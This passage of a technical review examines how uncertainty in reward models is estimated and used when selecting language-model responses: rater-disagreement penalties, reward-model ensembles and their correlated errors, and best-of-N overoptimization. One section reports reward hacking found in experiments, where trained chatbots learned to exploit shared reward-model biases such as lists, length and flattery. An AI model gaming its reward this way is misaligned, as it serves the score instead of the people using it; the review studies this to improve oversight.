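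The entropic value is also the solution to a game like the one Hahami and colleagues used, except that the adversary changes the mix of raters. In the example with β = 1, the adversary raises the share of dissatisfied raters from 50% to 98%. For normally distributed ratings, the penalty is again proportional to the variance, with a factor of β/2. This formula doesn't include the number of raters, so collecting more ratings doesn't shrink the penalty. At β = 0.5, response C has a value of 7.00 and response D has a value of 7.54, so the rule selects D even if a million people have rated both.

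Zou and colleagues call the gap between the average and the entropic value the risk premium. Their DARC-τ variant considers only responses whose premium is below a limit, which by default is the 25th percentile of the premiums for that prompt. About four of 16 candidates therefore remain eligible, even when raters agree almost equally about all 16.

Another variant, DARC-ε, limits how much entropic value can be given up for closer agreement between raters. Among the responses whose entropic value is within ε of the highest, it selects the one with the smallest spread. Suppose response E has an average of 7.4 and a spread of 0.2, which gives it an entropic value of 7.39. With ε = 0.25, only D and E qualify, and the rule selects E for its smaller spread, although its entropic value is 0.15 lower than D's.

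Adding a constant to every rating doesn't affect the entropic rule's choice, but doubling every rating has the same effect as doubling β. A β tuned on one reward model may therefore be far too high or too low for another whose ratings are on a different scale.

### Should a selector avoid divisive answers?

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that one penalty reflects uncertainty about the average rating and the other reflects aversion to risk, but they treat both as ways to demote controversial responses. Once the average is known, a developer who wants the highest average rating has no reason to penalize disagreement, so a developer who still penalizes it is making a decision about whom the answer should serve.

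One argument for penalizing rater variance is that ratings may not measure benefit evenly. The entropic rule is equivalent to maximizing the average of −e^(−β*R*), under which each extra point adds less than the one before. At β = 0.5, raising a rating from 1 to 2 counts 4.5 times as much as raising one from 4 to 5. This seems reasonable if a bad answer can lead someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine while an excellent one only saves them a few minutes. The developer also rarely knows who is asking, so a response that nobody hates is safer than one that a quarter of users would find useless.

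In the college-admissions example, the penalty can hurt the people it seems to protect. Mentioning the Pell Grant helps the poorer students a lot and slightly hurts the rest. The average gain is 1.2 points, but the standard deviation is 4.4. If we subtract λ times the standard deviation, any λ above 0.27 makes this answer score lower than one that leaves out the grant, which has a gain of zero for everyone. The standard deviation counts unusually high ratings against an answer as much as unusually low ones. The entropic rule is less harsh because it gives low ratings more weight, but it also rejects the grant answer once β exceeds about 0.19.

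Penalizing disagreement is also a mistake when there is a right answer and some raters miss it. Suppose 60% of raters recognize a surprising answer as correct and give it 5, while the rest give it 1. Its mean is 3.4 and its standard deviation is 1.96, so with λ = 0.5 its penalized score is 2.42, and it loses to a vague answer that everyone gives 3. More careful raters would solve this problem, but penalizing disagreement makes it worse.

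Generalizability theory can at least help keep irrelevant variation out of the penalty. In the running example, the variance of 0.85 among ratings of one response consists of 0.25 from harshness, 0.25 from slips and 0.35 from lasting differences of opinion. Harshness adds the same amount to every candidate's variance, so it doesn't affect their ranking if the penalty is on variance. Slips can affect the ranking, because some responses, such as long or confusing ones, may cause more of them. A clicking error doesn't mean that a user was badly served, so a developer who wants to avoid divisive answers should penalize only the lasting differences. As before, estimating those differences requires repeat ratings.

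A developer could also respond to a divided public without seeking a compromise. If the disagreement depends on who is asking, the chatbot could ask the user a question first or adapt its answer to them. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem when raters differ. The target could be the average person's preference, a group's, an individual's or a robust combination. Subtracting rater spread amounts to choosing a robust combination.

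### Raters who differ in reliability

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, by Liu, Lu and Sun, takes differences between raters into account while penalizing only the standard error. In its model, rater *a* prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ with a probability of

σ(*k*(*a*)[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)]),

where *k*(*a*) is the rater's "rationality", which depends on features such as age and education. A rater with a high *k* nearly always chooses the response with the higher reward, one with *k* = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative *k* tends to choose the worse response. When two answers are almost equally good, a rater with *k* = 0.5 provides only a quarter as much information about the reward as one with *k* = 1.

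The model uses one reward function for all raters, so it treats their differences as differences in reliability. A group with its own consistent tastes would seem less rational, because its choices would often conflict with the shared ranking. In the Pell Grant example, the poorer students could look like unreliable raters.

The reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and response. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the estimated reward is approximately normal around the true one in large samples, and they derive a standard error for each response. This error is larger when the training comparisons provide little information about the response's features, and it includes an extra amount because the raters' rationality is also estimated. The pessimistic rule selects the response with the highest lower confidence bound. With high probability, its expected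 shortfall from the best candidate is at most a constant divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons, so halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons. The constant depends on how well the data cover the best responses, much as in Jin and colleagues' result.

The proof satisfies the requirement for all candidates at once by bounding the error in the weights, which determine every score. This requires a wide margin when there are many weights. With the 2,048 used in the experiment, covering every possible response with 95% confidence would take a margin of about 46 standard errors instead of 1.96. For 128 candidates chosen without reference to the training data, about 3.5 would be enough.

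To test the method, the researchers drew 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, trained the model on 80% of them and used the rest to choose the training settings. Estimated rationality was 0.28 higher for raters aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, possibly the youngest raters, while fluent English added 0.009. Another language model then wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a larger reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the selected answers in place of people.

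| Candidates | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 2.7 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 5.5 |

Pessimistic selection scored higher every time, but it did not prevent overoptimization. Between 40 and 128 candidates, the score fell by 50.5 points for best-of-N and by 50.1 for pessimistic selection. Penalizing answers far from the language model's usual ones had a much larger effect. With 128 candidates, this penalty raised the best-of-N score from 244.3 to 342.5, and adding the pessimistic bound raised it by only another 3.4. Across the four versions of best-of-N, pessimism helped in 17 of 20 comparisons. The results have no error bars.

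The standard errors may have varied too little between responses to change many choices. The paper gives confidence intervals for the reward difference between two answers in two examples, a film review and a cocktail recipe. The estimated differences are 0.02 and 1.55, but both intervals extend 1.16 on either side. Two examples are weak evidence, and the calculation treats the errors in the two scores as independent although both scores use the same estimated weights. But if the standard errors are this similar within a prompt, the penalty is nearly the same for every response and has little effect on which one is selected.

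## What does disagreement within an ensemble of reward models measure?

The most common way to estimate the uncertainty of a reward score is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores for the same response differ. This needs no extra human ratings and gives each response its own value of *u*. If five models give a response scores ranging from 2 to 7, most of those scores must be wrong. But five scores of 4 could all be right or could all contain the same error.

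### Building an ensemble

The members of an ensemble must differ, and the easiest way to make them differ is to change the random seed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data. The seed determined the order of the training data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the data. For each member, they randomly counted each comparison twice or left it out, with equal probability. This is a form of bootstrapping, which imitates the effect of collecting a new dataset.

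In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) introduced differences earlier, by pretraining five versions of a language model with different seeds. They then turned each version into five reward models. This let them compare "finetune ensembles", whose members all start from the same pretrained model, with "pretrain ensembles", whose members each start from a different one.

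Full-size ensembles take a lot of compute, so many developers have the members share most of one network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, covers three such designs. One puts 20 small scoring networks, called heads, on top of a single frozen language model. Another trains eight adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the shared model. The third uses dropout, in which one network scores each response 20 times with different random parts switched off. Members that share more of the network are more likely to make the same errors.

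### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores *r*₁, …, *r*_J of *J* members:

- **mean:** the average of the scores
- **minimum:** the lowest score
- **mean minus variance:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five members give response A scores of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and response B scores of 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0 and 6.8.

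| Rule | A | B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.40 | B |
| Minimum | 2.80 | 2.00 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.99 | 1.90 | A |

B has the higher mean because of one very high score. Using the minimum score prevents overestimation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but one low score can also rule out a good response.

Bradley–Terry training complicates the last two rules because each member's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant specific to that member. Suppose two members both give answer A a 1, but the first gives answer B a 0 and the second gives it a 2. B has the larger variance. Adding 10 to both of the first member's scores changes none of its predictions, but A now has the larger variance, with scores of 11 and 1 against B's 10 and 2. The minimum is now always the second member's score. The constants don't affect choices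 based on the mean.

Eisenstein and colleagues solve this problem with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its heads and adapters and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook.

### The early studies

Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble variance could identify the most useful comparisons to label for reward models that judge summaries of Reddit posts. With a budget of 4,096 comparisons, choosing those with the highest variance produced a reward model no more accurate than choosing at random.

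To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on all the human data. This gave them the correct preference probability for every comparison, so they could measure the ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions of how likely a summary was to be preferred were well calibrated, but its variance was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

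Coste and colleagues reported much better results a year later. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, and they selected from up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules avoided overoptimization and raised the final gold score about 30% more than single reward models did. They also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. The mean then overoptimized, while the other two rules did not, and the improvement over single models reached about 75%.

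Training a language model with the ensemble's minimum reward or with a variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A KL penalty alone needed a weight of 0.2 to do so and noticeably lowered performance.

Random flips are an imperfect substitute for human disagreement because they affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones, which makes them more like clicking errors than differences of taste. The gold model also provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the labels could not contain a bias that the evaluation would penalize.

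Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Their 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but the accuracy tests missed large differences in which responses the models would select. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 candidates, they disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot answers.

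Pretrain ensembles benefited most from those differences. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an unselected one 90% of the time when a pretrain ensemble made the selection, 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually at or near the top. This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' result for noisy labels, but Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 candidates, so they optimized much less strongly against the scores.

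They also found five kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers contained lists. After training against a pretrain ensemble, roughly 50% of the chatbot's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the ensemble members gave high scores to the same feature, so combining their scores didn't help.

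### Errors that cancel and errors that survive

Afrin and Shihab explain such failures geometrically. Suppose two reward models overrate a response by 1 point and 3 points. We can plot these errors as the point (1, 3), which is the sum of (2, 2) and (−1, 1). The first part, (2, 2), lies on the diagonal, where both models make the same error, and the second is at right angles to it. Averaging the scores removes (−1, 1) and leaves an error of 2. The disagreement between the models depends only on (−1, 1), so it doesn't measure the error that remains.

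The same split works for any number of members. If *e*_j is member *j*'s error on a response and *ē* is the average error, then

average of *e*_j² = *ē*² + average of (*e*_j − *ē*)².

The left side is the members' average squared error, and the right side is the squared error of the mean score plus the disagreement. In the example, 5 = 4 + 1.

It follows that if two responses have the same average squared error, the one with *less* disagreement has the larger error in its mean score. Disagreement is a useful warning only when it rises and falls with the members' total error. These invented averages for three kinds of response show when it works:

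| Kind of response | Members' squared error | Disagreement | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Flattering | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

A penalty based on disagreement would work well for the unfamiliar responses, which have three times the error and three times the disagreement of ordinary ones. But it would penalize the flattering responses least, even though they have the largest error.

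In generalizability theory, reward models' disagreement about particular responses is residual variance. Errors that all the models share are counted in the response component, where they can't be distinguished from real differences between responses. The same is true of errors that human raters share.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose three reward models score an answer 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. The answer's true quality might be 4, with errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, or it might be 2, with errors of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation based on them can show which is true.

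Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. For every response, we can add any amount *h*(*x*, *y*) to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error without changing any score. The variances and correlations of the scores also stay the same, so a larger dataset of scores would not help separate true quality from shared error. Developers need either evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the two independent anchors discussed earlier, or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

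Adding more members doesn't remove a shared bias either. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider reward models drawn independently from one training process. As the ensemble grows, a language model trained on its mean score performs more like one trained on the average of all the reward models the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*J*, where *J* is the number of members. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average equals true quality, but if the process tends to produce reward models that overrate lists, a larger ensemble reproduces that bias more exactly. Their bound on the gap also grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so a useful guarantee under strong optimization may require a huge ensemble.

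### How many models is an ensemble worth?

If all members have the same error variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the error of the mean score has a variance of

(*J*σ² + *J*(*J* − 1)ρσ²)/*J*² = σ²(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)/*J*.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective size of the ensemble, the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate:

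*J*_eff = *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ).

An ensemble of five members with a correlation ρ of 0.5 has an effective size of 5/3, or about 1.7 independent models. Adding members can't raise the effective size above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective size of a panel of nine language-model judges from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could raise this to at most 2.6.

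The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error patterns but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been correct about 94% of the time. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. On RewardBench, the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes, and its 92.7% accuracy was below the best judge's 95.5%.

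Using models from different companies helped very little. Error correlations averaged about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation and lowered the panel's effective size to 1.94. These judges are no longer the latest models, so current panels may differ.

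Some of the correlation could come from items on which people also disagree, since a judge can be counted as wrong there for choosing the same label as a large minority of people. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Disagreement was a useful warning in this test. The majority verdict was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed and 9% of those where they were unanimous. Only 29 of the panel's 280 errors were unanimous. But the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, so a developer who checked every contested item would have reviewed about two thirds of the dataset and still missed those 29 errors.

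Afrin and Shihab found an even lower effective size, about 1.5, for four reward models from three families. That figure may be too low because their only anchor was a fifth model, and its mistakes look like errors shared by the other four.

### Overstatement and the number of candidates

A small error variance can still cause trouble when a developer selects the highest of many scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that, leaving aside any constant that applies to the whole prompt, the winning response's mean score exceeds its true quality by no more than

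√(2*v* ln N)

on average, where N is the number of candidates and *v* is the variance of the error in the mean score. This assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance *v*. The expected loss in quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice as large.

The table gives the bound when each reward model has an error variance of 1.

| Ensemble | *v* | 16 candidates | 256 candidates |
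|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 2.58 |
| Unlimited number of models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 2.35 |
| Five independent models | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.49 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it by only 41%, but that increase cancels the benefit of using an unlimited number of correlated models, whose bound with 256 candidates equals that of one model with 16.

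The actual overstatement is usually much smaller than the bound. In the previous section's example of equal noise, where the error variance was also 0.60, the average overstatement with 16 candidates was 1.06, against a bound of 1.82. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its own bound.

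A developer can't calculate the bound from the ensemble's scores alone, because *v* includes the common-mode error. That error is the most important part of *v*, and disagreement between the models doesn't measure it.

### Does a better rule help?

Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five reward models on grade-school math problems, where they could check every answer. The six were the mean, the minimum, an uncertainty penalty, the best single reward model, weights chosen to reduce correlated errors, and CARE, a published method that tries to model the causes of shared errors. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each problem. They tuned the methods on one set of problems and tested them on another 120.

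No rule did detectably better than the plain mean. With 32 candidates, the mean selected a correct answer to 10.0% of the problems, the best single model to 7.5% and CARE to 9.2%. The weights based on correlated errors reached 10.8%, which is one more problem out of 120 than the mean. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%, so every rule failed on most of the problems that had a correct candidate.

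The test was too small to rule out modest differences. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of the correlation-based weights ran from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the results may not apply to better models.

Averaging several reward models improved the choice of answer, but it improved the accuracy of the winning score much more. Five models selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and their overstatement was 0.107 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier audit with open-ended scores, going from one reward model to four reduced overstatement by 33% and 46% for two language models, but it reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%.

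### Does a better ensemble help?

*RewardUQ* compares ways of estimating uncertainty rather than ways of combining scores. It tests heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian method that calculates the uncertainty of a single linear scoring layer. Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses in a comparison don't overlap. Methods rank higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident mistakes.

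The Bayesian method ranked highest in most settings but ranked below the heads when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Versions that started from an existing reward model, trained on about 26 million preference pairs, did better than those that started from a general language model. This was especially true of the heads and the Bayesian method, which both leave the starting model unchanged.

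The likely reason is that these methods can use only the features that the starting model already extracts. If those features don't distinguish a well-supported answer from a confident-sounding one, none of the 20 heads can tell them apart, and they may all agree on the wrong answer. A better starting model reduces such errors, but the remaining ones still don't show up as disagreement.

The comparison used pairs from RewardBench, which are mostly clear-cut. It did not test whether the uncertainty estimates improve the selection of responses or remain accurate on responses produced by strong optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed under those conditions.

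### Ensembles and human panels

Disagreement within an ensemble measures how much its members' predictions differ, which can be very little even when raters are divided. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of comparisons between answers with and without headings, and 60% of raters prefer headings. Every member of the ensemble can learn from these data that the chance of a rater preferring headings is 60%, so the members agree almost perfectly about a question that divides people. More data would make their estimates of this split more precise.

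Now suppose that five members assess an unfamiliar kind of answer and give it a 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% chance of being preferred. The average is again 60%. The variance of a single rater's choice is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both examples, but it divides differently:

| Example | Disagreement among members | Average *p*(1 − *p*) within members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 0 | 0.240 | 0.24 |
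| Unfamiliar answer | 0.045 | 0.195 | 0.24 |

Researchers usually treat the first part as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatoric. *RewardUQ* states that this division assumes each response has one fixed reward and all the randomness is in the labels. A lasting difference of opinion between two groups of raters then counts as label noise, so the uncertainty estimate for the reward excludes it.

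The two kinds of disagreement can therefore occur in any combination.

| | Reward models agree | Reward models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters agree** | A familiar answer with clear quality, or an error that the models share | An unfamiliar answer that people would find easy to judge |
| **Raters disagree** | A familiar question of taste | An unfamiliar answer that also divides people |

Disagreement among raters and disagreement within an ensemble are partly related, because noisy labels make it harder for reward models to learn. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the variance among ensemble members started much higher with 25% of the labels flipped than with clean labels. But every comparison was equally likely to be flipped, so this result doesn't show that ensembles disagree more about the responses that divide people.

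The design of the ensemble also affects how much rater disagreement it can detect. Members that differ only in their seed all learn from the same labels, so their disagreement can't show how the rewards would change with different raters. Training each member on a bootstrap sample of the comparisons captures part of the uncertainty due to the choice of raters. A developer who knows which rater gave each label, as in MultiPref, could instead train each member on the labels of a different group of raters. Disagreement among the members would then partly reflect differences between those groups.

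In Kohli's rough comparison, simulated panels of ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three datasets, while the nine language-model judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The calculation favors people in two ways. It draws labels at random from everyone who labelled the item, so it misses the similarities among colleagues who had the same training. It also defines the correct answer as the human majority, so an error that most people make counts as correct.

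Afrin and Shihab's argument about identical scores also applies to human panels, so a developer can't use raters' marks to detect a preference for flattery that all the raters share. Whether this preference is an error depends on what the developer wants to measure. A random panel has no common-mode error when used to estimate what the population likes, but it may have a large one when used to estimate what helps people.

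An ensemble trained on those ratings can inherit the raters' shared errors, and its members' common starting model and training method can add others. New human ratings can reveal only the added errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, preferred and rejected answers contained lists about equally often, so the bias towards lists probably came from the reward models. People rating the later, list-filled answers could have exposed that bias, but they could not expose a bias towards flattery if they enjoyed the flattery as much as the reward models predicted.

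## Which uncertainty signals work best when responses are actually selected?

In the selection experiments published so far, the penalties that worked best were mostly based on properties of the reward model, such as how much its score changes when a response is reworded or how much the response differs from its training data. This evidence is uneven, because the main experiment with human raters contains unexplained inconsistencies and the clearest attempt to separate annotator disagreement from ensemble disagreement was run in a simulated grid world.

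### People's ratings of the selected answers

Zou and colleagues compared DARC with other selection methods on 500 prompts. Five people rated each selected answer from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had chosen it. The alternatives included:

- **Dropout:** scores each response eight times with different random parts of the reward model switched off, then subtracts the standard deviation of the scores.
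- **RBoN:** adds a small bonus for responses that the language model was likely to write.
- **Best-of-Poisson:** applies best-of-N to a random subset of the candidates.
- **Caution:** penalizes responses that look atypical.

| Selection method | Average rating | Rater spread | Average rating, most divided fifth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7.56 | 0.67 | 7.62 |
| RBoN | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.95 |
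| Dropout | 7.73 | 0.64 | 7.88 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.83 |
| Caution | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.81 |
| DARC, entropic rule | 7.84 | 0.60 | 8.18 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 8.11 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 8.34 |

DARC-ε did best. It picks the response with the smallest spread among those with nearly the best entropic value. It raised the average rating on the worst tenth of prompts from 6.73 to 7.62. The other two DARC rules matched Caution overall and beat it only on the prompts with the most disagreement.

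Best-of-Poisson uses no uncertainty estimate, yet it gained 0.23 points over best-of-N, nearly as much as Caution. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from selecting less aggressively. RBoN's gain of 0.15 is harder to explain, because with the stated weight of 0.02, a difference of 0.5 in average log-probability per word piece changes a response's score by only 0.01, which would rarely change which response is selected. The table has no error bars, so gaps of this size are weak evidence.

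DARC-ε's lead over best-of-N grew with disagreement about the best-of-N answer, from 0.13 points in the least divided fifth of prompts to 1.04 in the most divided. (The table above implies 0.72 for the most divided fifth, perhaps because the paper defines that group in more than one way.) One reason may be that averages close to 8 out of 10 leave more room for low marks than for high ones, so an answer that divides people usually has a few low marks pulling down its average. For example, best-of-N answered a question about transposing a product of two matrices with the right formula, a long explanation and a worked example. Raters gave it 3, 8, 6, 7 and 6, with one finding it repetitive and another praising its thoroughness. DARC-ε chose a shorter answer, which got 7, 7, 8, 8 and 7.

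The size of DARC-ε's lead over best-of-N is uncertain. A robustness check in the same paper, also using absolute ratings, puts the average lead at 0.13 points instead of 0.52, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A lead of 0.13 would be smaller than every other method's lead in the main table, though those might shrink too.

Changing the language model also mattered. After Zou and colleagues retrained it with a method that allows for wrong preference labels, plain best-of-N scored 8.17. Adding DARC-ε reduced the rater spread from 0.69 to 0.58 but left the average almost unchanged, at 8.15.

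### Did any method see human ratings of the candidates?

The paper describes a design in which one group of raters rates every candidate to guide selection and a separate group evaluates the result. If DARC had the first group's ratings while Caution and dropout relied on a reward model, the comparison would be unfair.

However, a later table in the paper gives exactly the same average, spread and figure for the worst tenth of prompts for DARC-ε when it uses only reward scores for reworded responses. The published examples also show five evaluation ratings per answer, and the protocol has only five raters per item, so none were left to guide selection. Most likely, then, no method saw human ratings of the candidates, and the 8.08 comes from rewording, so the experiment doesn't test rater variance itself.

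The benefit also doesn't seem to depend much on predicting rater variance accurately. Zou and colleagues sorted prompts by the gap between the rewording figure and the actual standard deviation of human ratings. On a trade-off score that combines average rating and agreement, DARC-ε's advantage was 0.85 where the two figures matched best and 0.65 where they matched worst. Mixing in rewrites that remove flattery and padding predicted human disagreement slightly better, but selecting responses with that mix lowered the average rating from 8.08 to 7.96. On a subset of answers chosen to contain flattery and padding, however, the mix raised the average for the worst tenth of prompts from 6.87 to 7.35.

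Rewording may work because it detects unreliable reward scores. Zou and colleagues count the riddle about overtaking a runner as a false positive because its score changed with rewording although raters agreed. For selecting responses, that change could be a correct warning, since a score that depends on formatting is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

### A metric that favors agreement

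The trade-off score is the average rating minus 1.99 times the standard deviation. An answer with an average of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 gets about 6.0, while one with 7.5 and 0.5 gets about 6.5. DARC-ε favors responses with a small spread, so it could do well on this metric without raising the average rating. Of its 0.76-point advantage over best-of-N, 0.52 comes from higher ratings and 0.24 from closer agreement. Zou and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and treat the metric as supporting evidence.

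DARC-ε and the metric overlap more in the automated tests, where both use the same rewording figure. On one set of prompts, DARC-ε lowered the average reward score from 4.52 to 4.38 but improved the trade-off score from −10.40 to −6.82. Two of DARC's trade-off scores for human ratings on the most divided prompts are about 0.3 higher than the formula gives. For DARC-ε, the paper reports 7.34, but 8.34 − 1.99 × 0.65 is 7.05. The average ratings are therefore a better basis for comparing the methods.

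### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Caution, the method of Yu and colleagues, has clearer evidence behind it because they tested it on problems with checkable answers. Its penalty for unfamiliar responses is

*u*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*P*(*x*, *y*) − *T*(*x*, *y*)‖²,

where *T* is the list of numbers that one layer of the reward model produces for a response and *P* is a second network's prediction of that list. They trained *P* on a language model's own answers to grade-school math problems from a dataset called GSM8K, without labels showing which were correct. Before combining the reward score and the penalty, they put both on a common scale.

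Selection can become less accurate when the second network predicts too well. Larger versions roughly halved the prediction error in training, but selection with them ended at 78% to 80% accuracy, against 81% to 82% for the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a strong network also learns to predict the features of unfamiliar responses, so its prediction error no longer flags them. Accuracy was also lower when the second network had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features. With 512 candidates, it was 74.9% at best, while Caution reached 81.0% at the same penalty weight.

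The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 (a harder set of math problems) and BIG-Bench Hard. The second network was trained only on GSM8K.

| Test | Reward score, best N | Reward score, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 | Score minus penalty, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

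On GSM8K, the penalty prevented nearly all of the fall and improved on the reward score's best result at any N. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar response worked better than combining familiarity with the reward score. The penalty therefore does more than correct the reward score, since familiar answers to these problems seem more likely to be right. That may not hold for open-ended prompts, where the most typical answer isn't necessarily the best.

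Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution also didn't give its final number in the required format, so a simple format check might have caught it too. The experiments also used only one small language model and mainly one reward model.

Zou and colleagues tested a simpler version of Caution than the original. They trained a classifier to recognize garbled responses and responses paired with the wrong prompt, and used its output as the penalty. This version's average rating of 7.82 is therefore weak evidence about how the original method would do with human raters.

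### When raters would agree but the score is wrong

Yu and colleagues used no human raters, but their arithmetic test shows that rater agreement doesn't make a reward model's score trustworthy. Each answer is either right or wrong, so ratings from people who checked carefully would have almost no spread for any of the 512 candidates, including the wrong answers that the reward model overrates. Subtracting even a perfect prediction of that spread would barely change any score, so selection would still end at about 71.5%.

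Less careful raters might disagree about a persuasive wrong solution, and their disagreement could then serve as a warning. But it would measure how hard the solution is to check, so a developer who hired better raters would lose that warning even though the labels would be more accurate.

### Limiting drift without estimating uncertainty

A selector can also be cautious without a separate uncertainty estimate for each response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only the reward scores and the probabilities that the language model assigned to its responses. It samples from a distribution that favors high scores but stays close to the original model, rather than always returning the highest-scoring candidate.

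The method measures closeness with the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. If *p*₀ is a response's original probability, the distribution with the best balance between reward and this penalty is

*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × max(0, (*r*(*y*) − *c*)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as before. Best-of-N with 512 candidates can make a rare, high-scoring response almost 512 times as likely. The new method draws candidates and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. Extra candidates bring the result closer to the same target distribution, so they don't push selection ever further towards extreme scores.

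Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can guarantee. In the worst case, the selected response falls short of the ideal one by at least

¼√(*C*ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary responses. *C*, which must be at least 16, measures how rarely the language model produces ideal responses. If it writes the one ideal response 1% of the time, *C* is 100. With a typical reward error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.25. A better language model can therefore reduce the possible loss even if the reward model stays the same.

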